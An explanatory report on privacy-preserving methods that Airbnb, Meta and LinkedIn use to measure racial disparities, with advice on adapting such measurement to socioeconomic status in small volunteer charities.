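Three large companies have used some of these methods to measure racial gaps. In Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which began in 2020, a third party judges how a user's race would be perceived from their first name and photo, instead of asking the user. Airbnb receives these judgments only in aggregate. Measuring perceived race makes sense here because hosts may discriminate based on what they see.

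Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) measures how often hosts or the system confirm a booking after a guest clicks "Reserve". Fortune (2022) reported rates of 91.4% for Black guests and 94.1% for white guests in a sample of 750,000 requests from 2021. By December 2024, the gap had halved and the rate for Black guests was almost 95%, according to VRMA's *Airbnb's Quest to Tackle Racial Discrimination* (2024). Airbnb attributes the improvement partly to changes it made, but a comparison over time can't establish how much they contributed. In September 2026, Airbnb's website still described the project as in use and presented the 2024 update as the latest results.

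*Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021) announced a plan to combine surveys with estimates from surnames and postcodes. In July 2022, Meta began inviting American Instagram users to answer one question about race or ethnicity. According to Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022), the polling company YouGov collected the answers under random codes, split them into shares for three universities, and had to delete the originals within 30 days. The universities would add noise to the totals before returning them to Meta.

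The announcement contained no results, and it's unclear whether the survey continues. Axios (2025) reported that Roy Austin, who led the civil rights team that supported the survey, left Meta in January 2025. In its human rights report for 2025, Meta (2026) describes its responsible AI work without mentioning race measurement, though that doesn't prove the work has stopped.

Meta was under legal pressure to reduce racial gaps in housing advertisements. According to the US Justice Department's summary of its case against the company, Meta built a new delivery system under a 2022 settlement, and an outside reviewer had published five reports on Meta's compliance by the end of 2024. The department says court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026.

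LinkedIn's programme is the most recent, and Osoba and colleagues report that it is in regular use. It divides the data between two teams. The responsible AI team has each member's estimated probability of belonging to each of six racial groups, and the product team has the scores and outcomes from the system under test. The teams encrypt their data and match the records without exposing members' identities. The responsible AI team then calculates weighted totals from encrypted scores it can't read, and the product team decrypts only those totals. The software deletes the individual records afterwards.

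LinkedIn also randomises the survey answers it holds, but changes only 5.26% of them. Its *ε* is 4.5, which allows a ratio of 90, compared with 3 for the coin toss. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak protection by itself and rely mainly on the encryption and deletion.

Tests of two ranking systems found no statistically significant racial gaps. That is mildly reassuring, but LinkedIn looked for groups whose confidence intervals didn't overlap, and there can be a real difference between groups even when their intervals overlap. Both teams also work for LinkedIn, so outsiders have to trust the company to run the test properly.

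### What carries over to socioeconomic status

The safeguards work for any attribute, but these companies' methods for estimating race don't work for socioeconomic status. The American census tables behind LinkedIn's surname method don't include income or parental occupation. A first name and a photo would also be a poor guide to whether someone's father was a solicitor or a cleaner.

Race in the United States also has standard official categories, which Osoba and colleagues consider essential to their approach. They question the value of measuring fairness for an attribute when the people involved haven't agreed on its definition. Status has at least five common measures, so a platform should choose one with its volunteers before it surveys them. It can estimate status from postcodes and skills, but it will depend more heavily on the survey to check those estimates.

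### What a small charity could afford

A short online form, random codes and a university willing to return a table of totals would give a small charity much of the protection of LinkedIn's system for little money. The charity shouldn't try to build that system, because Osoba and colleagues found that testing software shared between two parties cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable software for one.

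The number of volunteers is a harder limit. If a charity gets 100 answers, the standard error of the gap in match rates is about 9 points, so only a gap of nearly 20 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. Charities that use the same matching software could pool their surveys, or ask the company that runs it to survey volunteers at all of them. If the company invited 3,000 volunteers and a third responded, it would have the 1,000 answers it needs for a reliable overall comparison.

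A charity with 30 volunteers should probably not run a survey, because the totals could identify people and would be too imprecise to use. The coordinator could instead phone the volunteers who haven't had a role for several months and ask what got in the way.
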